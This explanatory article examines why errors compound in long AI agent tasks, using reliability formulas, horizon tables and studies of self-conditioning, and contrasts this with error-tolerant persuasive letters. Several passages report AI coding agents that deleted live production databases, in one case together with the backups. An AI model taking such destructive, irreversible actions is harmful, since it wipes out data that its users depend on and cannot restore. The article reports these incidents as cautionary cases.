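# Why errors compound in multi-step AI agent tasks but are often forgiven in persuasive messages

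## What is being compared?

Language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write new text in answer to a request. Sometimes a person reads what the model writes. At other times, software turns the model's text into actions, such as running code or filling in a web page, and returns each result so that the model can choose its next action. A model used this way is called an agent. Agents have a reputation for failing at long tasks because of one error, while a message from the same model can persuade a reader despite several errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that report, lists lower reliability on projects with many steps among the weaknesses of current models.

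### Two jobs, three mistakes in each

Suppose a company gives one model two jobs. The first is to move the company's customer database to a new system. This takes 40 steps, such as creating the tables, copying the customers, copying the orders, attaching each order to a customer, and rebuilding the small programs that calculate invoices. Most steps use the results of earlier ones. The second job is to write a charity's fundraising letter, which goes out by email to 100,000 people.

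Suppose the agent makes three mistakes during the migration. At step 6, it sets up the telephone column to hold whole numbers. No error appears, but when the data arrive at step 14, the column drops every leading zero, leaving the sales staff with phone numbers that do not work. At step 19, the agent copies only the first half of the orders. Some of the next dozen steps stop with an error because they need a missing order, and others run but produce wrong balances. At step 35, the agent means to clear out a test copy but types the address of the live database and deletes the customer records. Any one of these mistakes, left uncorrected, would have been enough to deny the company the working database it wanted.

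Damage like that at step 19 also occurs in real migrations. *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) covers migrations from Oracle to PostgreSQL, two widely used database systems. Stored procedures, functions and indexes were among the objects that failed most often when the table structure they relied on did not match. The paper treats this as a sign that dependencies matter, but not as causal proof.

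The letter also contains three mistakes. It misspells "receive". It gives the number of meals the charity provided last month as 5,000, when it was 4,000. It appeals to the reader's love of their grandchildren, although half the people on the mailing list are under 30. Most readers will overlook the misspelling, few can know that the number of meals is wrong, and some of the younger ones will find the mention of grandchildren odd and close the email.

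In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested a mistake much like the last one. They showed 642 people in the United States six short appeals from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were matched to a different sort of person, and some were untargeted. Matched appeals drew 13.7% of the bonus on average, mismatched ones 11.0%, and untargeted ones 11.1%. Mismatched appeals therefore missed the gain from good targeting but did hardly any worse than untargeted ones. In the team's other experiment, with 658 people, matching brought no significant gain in donations, though mismatching did lower them. The sums are tiny and the appeals competed for the same ten cents, so the results are better evidence of which appeals people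 preferred than of how much a real mailing would raise.

### The claim

A step is one action or decision on which the rest of a task may depend. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, whatever system attempts it. One-shot persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief or behaviour in a single message, like the letter, or in a single sitting, like one conversation with a chatbot. The model may write a thousand words in that one shot, but it does not have to act on the reader's reply to the first paragraph before writing the second.

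The claim under examination has two parts. The first is about how mistakes combine. Give each required step of the migration a 1 if it comes out right and a 0 if it does not. The result of the whole job is the product

S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₄₀

and one zero anywhere makes it zero. Before the run, when nobody knows which steps will go wrong, the same multiplication applies to the chances of getting each step right, so every added step lowers the chance of finishing. (Chen and colleagues regard the version with independent errors as a useful null model, which experiments have yet to confirm as a law.) In the letter, mistakes are supposed to subtract:

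E = E₀ − c₁ − c₂ − c₃

Here E₀ is the effect of a letter with no mistakes, and each c is the loss from one mistake. If a letter with no mistakes would bring in 50 gifts and each mistake reduces that by five, a letter with three mistakes would bring in 35.

"Subtract" is a little stronger than necessary. If each mistake drove away a tenth of the remaining donors, the losses would multiply, and the letter would bring in about 36 gifts. Hardly any experiment could distinguish that from the 35 gifts expected if the losses subtract. The two jobs differ in the size of the factor, which is about 0.9 for a mistake in the letter and 0 for an unrepaired mistake at a required step of the migration.

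The second part of the claim is about who or what receives the mistake. A reader who sees "recieve" supplies the right word without effort. Database software that receives a valid command with the wrong address carries it out at that address, and a bank that receives a valid but wrong account number will often pay it. Either part of the claim could hold without the other. For instance, nobody corrects the false number of meals, but the letter still succeeds because few readers notice the error and because counting gifts does not measure whether the letter is true.

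### How researchers keep score

That last point applies more widely, because people who test agents and people who test persuasion score results differently.

Tests of AI agents usually measure complete success. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of tasks on websites, gives credit only when a run satisfies every item on the marking list. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking procedures. A full pass requires meeting every requirement, and failing a mandatory one reduces the score to zero. Many such tests also report partial credit. *AgentTime* (2026), which collects the scoring rules of several tests, notes that OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks, awards points for each checkpoint but counts a task as complete only at a perfect score. *ClawForge* (2026) uses the same checks to report both complete success and partial credit, to distinguish near misses from early failures.

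Persuasion researchers count how many people a message influences. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Their study at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model arguing for one side, while a control group flipped through information cards on a screen. The researchers then compared how many people in each group had changed their minds, agreed to sign a petition or given up part of a bonus. They report the result as an odds ratio, in which 1 means that the model was no more persuasive than the cards. A model can score well on this measure even if it has no effect on many of the participants.

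An invented example shows how much a score depends on the scoring rule. An agent attempts ten migrations of 40 steps each and gets 12 of the 400 steps wrong, spread over seven of the migrations. It scores 3 out of 10 if only error-free migrations count, but 388 out of 400, or 97%, if each correct step earns credit. In the persuasion case, 1,000 people read the charity's letter and 1,000 similar people do not. A day later, 130 of the readers and 100 of the non-readers say they would support the charity. The persuasive effect, meaning the average change against a control group, is 3 percentage points. If the letter had to convince every reader, it would score zero, as would even a very good letter.

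Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of this exercise on real agents in *Messier*, using results from 30 agent tests. They write the strict rule as a product of zeros and ones, as above, and call it all-pass scoring. Three of the tests kept several separate results for each task, so the researchers could rescore the same runs under more lenient rules. These three tests cover legal work (HarveyAI-Lab), office work (TheAgentCompany) and conversations in which the agent has to use tools (τ²-bench).

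| Test | Checks per task (average) | Every check passed | Partial credit | At least half the checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | about 60 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | about 3 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench | about 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

When a task has 60 checks, an agent can look hopeless under one scoring rule and get credit for nearly a third of the work under another. About one in twelve runs on HarveyAI-Lab passed at least 80% of the checks and still counted as a failure. The choice of rule affected the agents' scores much more than their ranking, which barely changed. With only five to eighteen agents in each test, though, this is weak evidence about agents in general.

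Part of the contrast between agents and letters comes from how we measure success in each. I don't think all of it does, because someone who pays for a migration needs it to work.

A company may still have no usable database after a migration that gets 97% of the steps right. Scores can also be low even with partial credit. *WebArena-Pro* records which items depend on which, and when a prerequisite fails, everything that depends on it fails too. Under that rule, a migration that goes wrong at step 5 earns 4 points out of 40 if the remaining 35 steps all depend on that step. Leniency makes more sense for legal work, since a lawyer may be glad to have a draft that passes 55 out of 60 checks.

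### Four features that come apart

The migration and the letter differ in four ways at once, and other jobs mix the four differently.

One difference is whether the job needs every part to work. The migration needs most of its steps, though a few, such as adding explanatory notes to the tables, could fail without harm. The letter can do without most of its parts, but one or two are essential. If the link to the donation page is dead, a reader who wants to give still won't have the right address. Persuasion that has to win over several named people in turn has more of these essential parts.

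Readers repair errors without being asked, and engineers can build some repair into software. Madden (2026), writing for the company that makes the database management tool Prisma, describes a new version of it in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. The tool checks the database before and after each operation, and refuses to start a migration if the database is not in the state the migration requires. These checks would stop many wrong commands, but probably not the mistake at step 6, because checking that the telephone column exists doesn't show whether it can hold a leading zero.

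It also matters whether anyone can undo an action. A mistake like the one at step 35 has actually happened. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported in July 2026 that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had entered the address of a live database where Prisma expected a disposable one. Madden explains that the older Prisma wipes that disposable database at the start of every run without asking, so the run wiped the live one, deleting all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, adds that the agent itself stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. It was too late to prevent the loss, but the developer could recover or rebuild most of the content from backups and other sources. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes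 entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, and the hosting provider's system then wiped the backups as well. A letter is no easier to recall once it has been sent, but its mistakes usually matter less, so the charity seldom needs to recall it.

The last difference is how the attempts are arranged. The migration's steps run one after another, and step 20 has to work with whatever step 19 left. Each of the letter's 100,000 copies is a separate attempt, and if a reader in Leeds deletes it, a reader in Cardiff is no less likely to give. The mailing can therefore tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a database migration. M+R's *Benchmarks Study*, which covers 180 charities and other non-profit organisations, puts the typical response rate for a fundraising email in 2025 at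 0.05%. A mailing to 100,000 people brings in about 50 gifts and $5,400, and the other 99,950 attempts fail. But separate attempts can still share a fault. The false number of meals is in every copy, and if a newspaper reports it, the charity may lose donors across the whole list at once.

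## How quickly do small errors ruin a long task?

Suppose the agent in the database migration gets each step right 99% of the time, and imagine it attempting the same 40-step job 1,000 times. About 990 attempts survive the first step. Of those, 99% survive the second, which leaves about 980. By the end of step 40, about 669 attempts are still free of mistakes, so the chance of a clean migration is about 67%. If p is the per-step reliability (the chance of getting a single step right) and n is the number of required steps, then

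chance of success = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With a 95% success rate per step, the same agent would complete only 13% of its migrations without a mistake. This assumes that the job needs every step, that errors at different steps are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that nobody corrects mistakes. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real agent, but the estimate is a useful starting point.

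| Required steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

An agent that makes one error per attempt on average has a 36% or 37% chance of finishing without any, whether its error rate is one in 20 over 20 steps, one in 100 over 100 steps, or one in 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Some attempts contain two or three errors, which leaves a little over a third with none. With an average of two errors per attempt, about 14% of attempts are error-free, and with an average of three, about 5%. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps is therefore enough to quickly estimate an agent's chance of an error-free attempt.

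### A rule from rocket engineering

Engineers call a system that works only if every part works a series system, and they calculate its reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. This rule is called Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, describe Lusser as a mathematician whom the makers of the V-1, Germany's flying bomb of the Second World War, consulted after their first ten missiles failed despite high-quality parts. But according to the biography in the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection*, he worked on the design of the V-1 and developed the law in Huntsville, after joining Wernher von Braun's rocket team there in 1953. The mathematics is much older, since the same multiplication gives the probability of throwing two sixes.

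*Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, 1956), a handbook written for the US government, shows how unreliable a machine with good parts can be. Its example is a device with 100 vacuum tubes, each with a 93% chance of lasting 100 hours, and 1,000 other parts that average a 98% chance. The whole device has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting 100 hours. With a tenth as many parts, it would have about a 6% chance.

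The handbook also covers the opposite arrangement, in which a spare takes over when a part fails, so the system stops only if the part and all its spares fail. With two parts that are each 90% reliable, the system's reliability is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. The charity's mailing is closer to this arrangement, because one copy of the letter can bring in a gift no matter how many others fail.

### How long a task can an agent manage?

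Someone choosing work for an agent usually needs the formula the other way round. Given the agent's reliability, how many steps can it take on before its chance of success falls to some level s? Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, and therefore

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the number of steps, H, that a language model can complete with probability s of making no errors. If the model gets each step right with probability p, then H = ln(s) / ln(p). An agent that is 99% reliable at each step therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error.

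| Per-step reliability | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon anywhere in the table, as it does from 1% to 0.5%. But as the error rate falls, each halving becomes a smaller gain in percentage points. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% would be obvious on any test of single steps, yet it lengthens the 50% horizon only from about three steps to about seven. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps, though the improvement would hardly show on such a test.

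Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To complete a one-step task half the time, a model needs 50% reliability per step. It needs 71% for two steps, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. On a chart of single-step accuracy, progress would appear to slow, even though the task length doubled each time.

Pessimists rely on the same arithmetic. The forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a pessimistic commenter who says that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" and yet "merely doubles" the length of text a model can keep coherent. Both camps accept the doubling but disagree about how hard the next halving will be, which the formula does not predict.

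Reid Collins, a reporter who interviewed Lusser in the mid-1950s, recalls in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* that Lusser thought nobody could ever go to the Moon because too many things could go wrong. Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969. Lusser was right to multiply the reliabilities of the parts, but he underestimated how reliable engineers could make them.

A company that needs its database will want better than a 50% chance of success. The step horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises, and by the same proportion for every agent, because ln p cancels when one horizon is divided by another. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent that completes 69-step jobs half the time could therefore take on 22 steps if the company wanted an 80% chance of success, and a single step if it wanted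 99%.

To have an even chance of completing the 40-step migration, an agent can average no more than about one error in every 58 steps, and for a 99% chance, no more than about one in 4,000. An agent may therefore give an impressive demonstration, which takes only one success, long before anyone can leave it to do the same job unsupervised.

### Does a long text have to drift into error?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, applied the formula to the way language models write. An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. LeCun's argument accompanied *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness.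 He treated each token as a required step. If e is the chance that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens, or a few sentences. At 0.1%, it would halve about every 700 tokens. LeCun (2024) repeated the formula in slides for a talk at Harvard, calling the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still describing these models as doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

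The argument often comes with an explanation of why a model that has gone wrong would stay wrong. The commenter in *Contra LeCun* gives the example of a model that, while writing about a chess game, says the queen has been captured when it is still on the board. The books the model learned from seldom contain that kind of mistake, so it has had little training in continuing from one. It treats the capture as real, and its next moves make even less sense. In this explanation, the error rate rises after a mistake, whereas (1 − e)ⁿ assumes it stays constant.

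LeCun's definition counts a token as an error only if it leaves the whole set of correct answers, so a harmless synonym is not an error. The definition therefore already allows for the critics' point that a correct answer can take many forms. That point has more force against a technical version of the argument, made by a commenter in the discussion under *Contra LeCun*. The commenter shows that if a model's choices differ even slightly from those of human writers, a long text by the model becomes exponentially less probable, judged by human habits, than a typical human text of the same length. The essayist replies that the model doesn't need to reproduce human habits so exactly. Two novelists would fail the same test against each other, yet both might write good books.

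Later text can also correct earlier text. In a comment below the essay, the writer Gwern argues that this refutes LeCun outright. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of ending with the right answer can rise as the text grows, whereas under (1 − e)ⁿ it can only fall. Gwern's argument holds if only the final answer matters, as in most mathematics tests. It would not hold for a legal contract in which both the mistake and the correction stayed on the page.

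LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of token errors is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Miranda accepts the algebra but treats whether it describes real systems as a question for experiment. The proposed test compares LeCun's curve with a model in which the system can go off track and has some chance of recovering at each step. If the second fits better, (1 − e)ⁿ is a poor description of the systems people use.

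Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens hardly matter. Once a writer has typed "the United States of", the next word is nearly certain. Other tokens carry a fact, a "not" or a change of subject, and a mistake there can lead the model to write several fluent paragraphs in support of the wrong claim. Arbuzov and colleagues call these key tokens and give them their own error rate:

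chance of success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and errors elsewhere are negligible, its chance of being correct is about 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, the chance would be about 0.004%.

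This is a large improvement, but the shape of the curve depends on how k grows with length. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens, and its chance of being correct drops to about 0.01%. The decline is still exponential, though about eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose instead that k grows more slowly than the text. If it grows with the square root of the length, a text four times as long has only twice as many key tokens. If it stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of critical decisions, extra length eventually has almost no effect on the chance of being correct.

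The 9% figure does not establish any of this, because it is a share of tokens and does not show how that share changes with length. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one test. Their assumption also seems more plausible for an essay than for a database migration, because a database with twice as many tables probably gives an agent about twice as many chances to do serious damage.

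For agents, it makes more sense to count actions than tokens. An agent may write several hundred tokens before running one command, and any slip it corrects along the way is gone before the command runs. The per-step reliability p already includes those corrections. LeCun's argument then becomes a claim about actions, and its strength depends on how closely real actions fit the four assumptions.

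### Which way do the assumptions err?

If a job can succeed without some of its steps, pⁿ underestimates the chance of success. When ten of the migration's 40 steps are optional, an agent that is 99% reliable on each step has a 74% chance of getting the required ones right, compared with 67% for all 40. Henney's handbook notes a similar limitation in its formulas for electronic equipment, which class each device as either working or failed, although a radar with reduced range may still be useful.

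The formula also underestimates the chance of success when errors can be repaired, sometimes by a great deal. Another of Henney's examples is a device with 50 tubes and 500 other parts that breaks down every 7.4 hours on average, so its chance of running for a full day without a fault is about 4%. But if a technician can fix each fault in an hour, about 15% more devices are enough to keep the required number running. An agent's mistakes do this little harm only if something detects them and the damage is reversible.

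When errors depend on one another, the chance of completing a task can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent understands the old database in half of its attempts and makes no mistakes, while in the other half it misunderstands the database and gets 2% of steps wrong. Its average reliability is 99%, so the formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. The true chance is 57%, because the errors are concentrated in attempts that would probably have failed anyway. If every attempt instead contained exactly one error, the average would still be 99%, but no attempt would succeed.

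When one mistake causes others, the later ones don't affect the result under strict scoring, because the attempt has already failed. But if researchers include them when calculating the agent's average reliability, they get a value of p that is too low for an attempt still on track, and the formula underestimates the agent's chance of success.

Error rates also change because some steps are harder than others, which can make estimates of success too high or too low. If 39 steps of the migration are 99.9% reliable and one is 50% reliable, the true chance of success is 48%, but putting the ordinary average of the 40 reliabilities into pⁿ gives 58%. Henney avoids this error by using the geometric mean, which gives the correct product when raised to the nth power.

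An error rate that changes with the length of the task is harder to correct for. Reliability measured on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones if the rate rises with length, and underestimate it if the rate falls. On repetitive tasks with one correct output, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell faster than pⁿ, typically dropping at lengths between about 10 and 300. Its proposed explanation is that errors at different positions reinforce one another.

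Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different mechanism for errors in tasks such as long arithmetic. Language models use a process called attention to draw on earlier parts of a text, and each use is slightly inexact. Raju and Netrapalli argue that these inaccuracies do no harm until their total crosses a threshold, and then the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the rate of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though not all. If they are right, near-perfect results on short tasks may be a poor guide to how close a model is to the threshold.

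Both studies concern repetitive exercises, which are very different from a task like migrating a database. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues assumed a constant error rate only when deriving the step horizon, and in their experiments the error rate rose as the task went on.

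## Does one mistake make an agent's next mistake more likely?

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. It then gets one word per turn and replies with the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

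The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and had them answer without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. Even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the attempts were still free of mistakes by turn 15. A model that was 99% reliable on each turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below half. The models could look up numbers or add them almost without error over long runs when they had only one of these things to do, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

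### Rewriting the history

The team also scored each turn on whether the model had correctly added the new number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This way, an old mistake did not count again. Accuracy on this measure fell too as the attempts went on. Two possible reasons were that the model's context (the text it works from, which here included the whole conversation so far) was getting longer and that it was filling up with wrong answers.

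To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier reply was right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when more of the replies were wrong. The team calls this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context.

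Earlier mistakes may make later ones more likely because of the way models learn. Models are trained largely to predict how a text will continue, and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency usefully lets a model pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in a user's request. This may be why larger models were no better protected from the effect. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still lost accuracy as the share of wrong replies rose.

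Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so early, though, because it begins only after a mistake, and an attempt counted as lost at its first mistake. To lose half the attempts in 15 turns, the model must have averaged an error rate of at least 4.5% per turn in attempts that were still correct. Its first turn was nearly perfect, so the error rate probably rose even in attempts with no earlier mistakes.

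*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how strongly errors cluster when models track a changing situation in written reasoning. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, or 2.87 times as high. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls this kind of ratio "stickiness". At these rates, a 40-step job has a 28% chance of containing no errors, compared with 26% if errors were independent and had the same average rate of about 3.3%. Clustering therefore makes a perfect run slightly more likely, but the runs that do go wrong have more errors to repair.

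Clustering alone also doesn't show that one error causes the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. When it ran on GPT-4, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Some files are harder to edit than others, which would produce the same pattern even if the agent had no memory of its failures. The invented histories are better evidence because Sinha and colleagues changed the errors and kept the task the same.

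### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

When the Qwen3 models were set to write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may have made these models less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

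Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. In a separate test, the team measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six words, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

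*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning gives less protection against earlier mistakes on harder problems. The study gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, first without and then with one or two wrong solutions that the model had to check before writing its own. Most of the open models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on the mathematics problems with wrong solutions present. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52% to 19%, GPT-5's from 88% to 82%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94% to 90%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their scores. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts still resembled the wrong one in structure.

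*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports something similar for seven open models on multiple-choice science questions. When mistakes were already in the conversation, over 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated one of them.

The running-total task was perhaps an easy case for reasoning models, since each turn needs only the last total and one new number. An agent migrating a database has to keep using its own earlier work. That is more like Cheng and colleagues' experiment, though the stronger models there lost only a few points.

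### An older version of the problem

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car heading for a ditch, so the program may not learn how to recover when a small error steers the car toward one.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple version. Suppose that at each of H steps the learner has a probability ε of making its first error, and that after this error it gets everything wrong. If the first error comes at step t, the learner gets H − t + 1 steps wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

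expected wrong steps = Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) ≈ εH²/2

where the approximation holds as long as εH is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, the learner gets an average of 0.8 steps wrong in a 40-step task and 3.2 in an 80-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the damage. A learner that recovered immediately would average 0.04 and 0.08. Both learners have the same chance of a perfect run, about 96% over 40 steps. The square of the task length describes how much goes wrong after the first error, and has no bearing on how soon that error comes.

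Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, which was to let the learner act and then have the expert give the right action for the situations it reached. The damage then grows only in proportion to the task's length, provided the expert could recover from those situations with little further damage. Some condition like this is necessary, because the 2020 paper proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid growth with the square of the length, even if the learner can consult the expert during training.

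*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reaches a milder result for plain copying. It assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner is trained to give the expert's actions the highest possible probability. Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations the learner needs to behave like the expert over a whole run does not depend on the length of the run. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower the error rate per step enough to compensate for the extra steps. This works if one set of rules covers the whole task, but if every step needs its own rule, a longer task again requires more demonstrations.

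Language models first learn to imitate human text, so the theory fits the earlier example of a model that loses track of a chess queen. Later training often lets a model act and rewards it for good results, which gives it practice with situations its own actions created. This resembles the 2011 remedy and fits Sinha and colleagues' first explanation for why their reasoning models did better.

### More steps or more text?

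*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks across 10,664 attempts. Most were small or old by 2026 standards, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several versions of Llama and Qwen2.5. The tasks were keeping account balances up to date, tracking a variable as its value changed, applying a series of edits to a short text, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links.

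For the first three tasks, Mittal compared ways of delivering the same instructions. When the model got one instruction per turn and kept the full history, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When it kept only a shortened history, each doubling cut them by about 50%. When it got all the instructions in one message, each doubling cut them by 33%, which was not significantly different from the 36% with full history. However, the success rate started lower.

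Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The results show that cutting the history can backfire, but they are weaker evidence that length is harmless, because the shortened history also left out work the model may have needed. Keeping only the most recent turns helped in the running-total experiment, where the model needed only the latest total.

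The formula pⁿ described the success rates better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Both findings can be true if most of the drop came after the first error, when the run had already failed. Mittal reports that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through and that models rarely recovered from it.

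On the tool task, the success rates of some of the better models fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with 8 links, so the formula predicts 76% with 16, but it succeeded in only 13%. Over the same increase in links, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, while the formula predicts 45%. However, every score on this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each appears to come from only 15 attempts. One of the smaller models improved with more links, from 7% with 4 to 33% with 16.

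### A claim of faster decay

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) go further in *Beyond pass@1*. They argue that an agent that makes an error tends to persist in it, so success falls faster than pⁿ, the rate expected if each of n steps succeeded independently with probability p. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, making 23,392 attempts. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

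Two models completed fewer of the longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. The paper's baseline treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% of long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks, which implies 28.6% of medium ones, but it completed 12.1%.

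Results from the other models support the claim much less strongly. The table uses the same baseline for all ten models and extends it to very long tasks by assuming they are eight times as long as short ones. The third column shows the prediction based on the average score on short tasks. The fourth shows the average of separate predictions for each model, which is fairer because the strong models keep succeeding after the weak ones have failed.

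| Tasks | Actual success | Predicted from the average | Predicted model by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | – | – |
| Medium | 59.8% | 58% | 62% |
| Long | 50.5% | 34% | 46% |
| Very long | 52.1% | 11% | 29% |

For the ten models as a group, success fell more slowly than the formula predicts. It was close to both predictions on medium tasks and higher than both on long ones. Six of the models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, but eight did better than predicted on long ones, including Mistral Nemo, whose score stayed at 12.1% when the prediction dropped to 8%.

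This doesn't establish the opposite claim, because nobody measured whether a long task has four times as many steps. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while a software task of the same duration may need 15 to 25. With partial credit, average scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 for short tasks to 0.71 for very long ones, while scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

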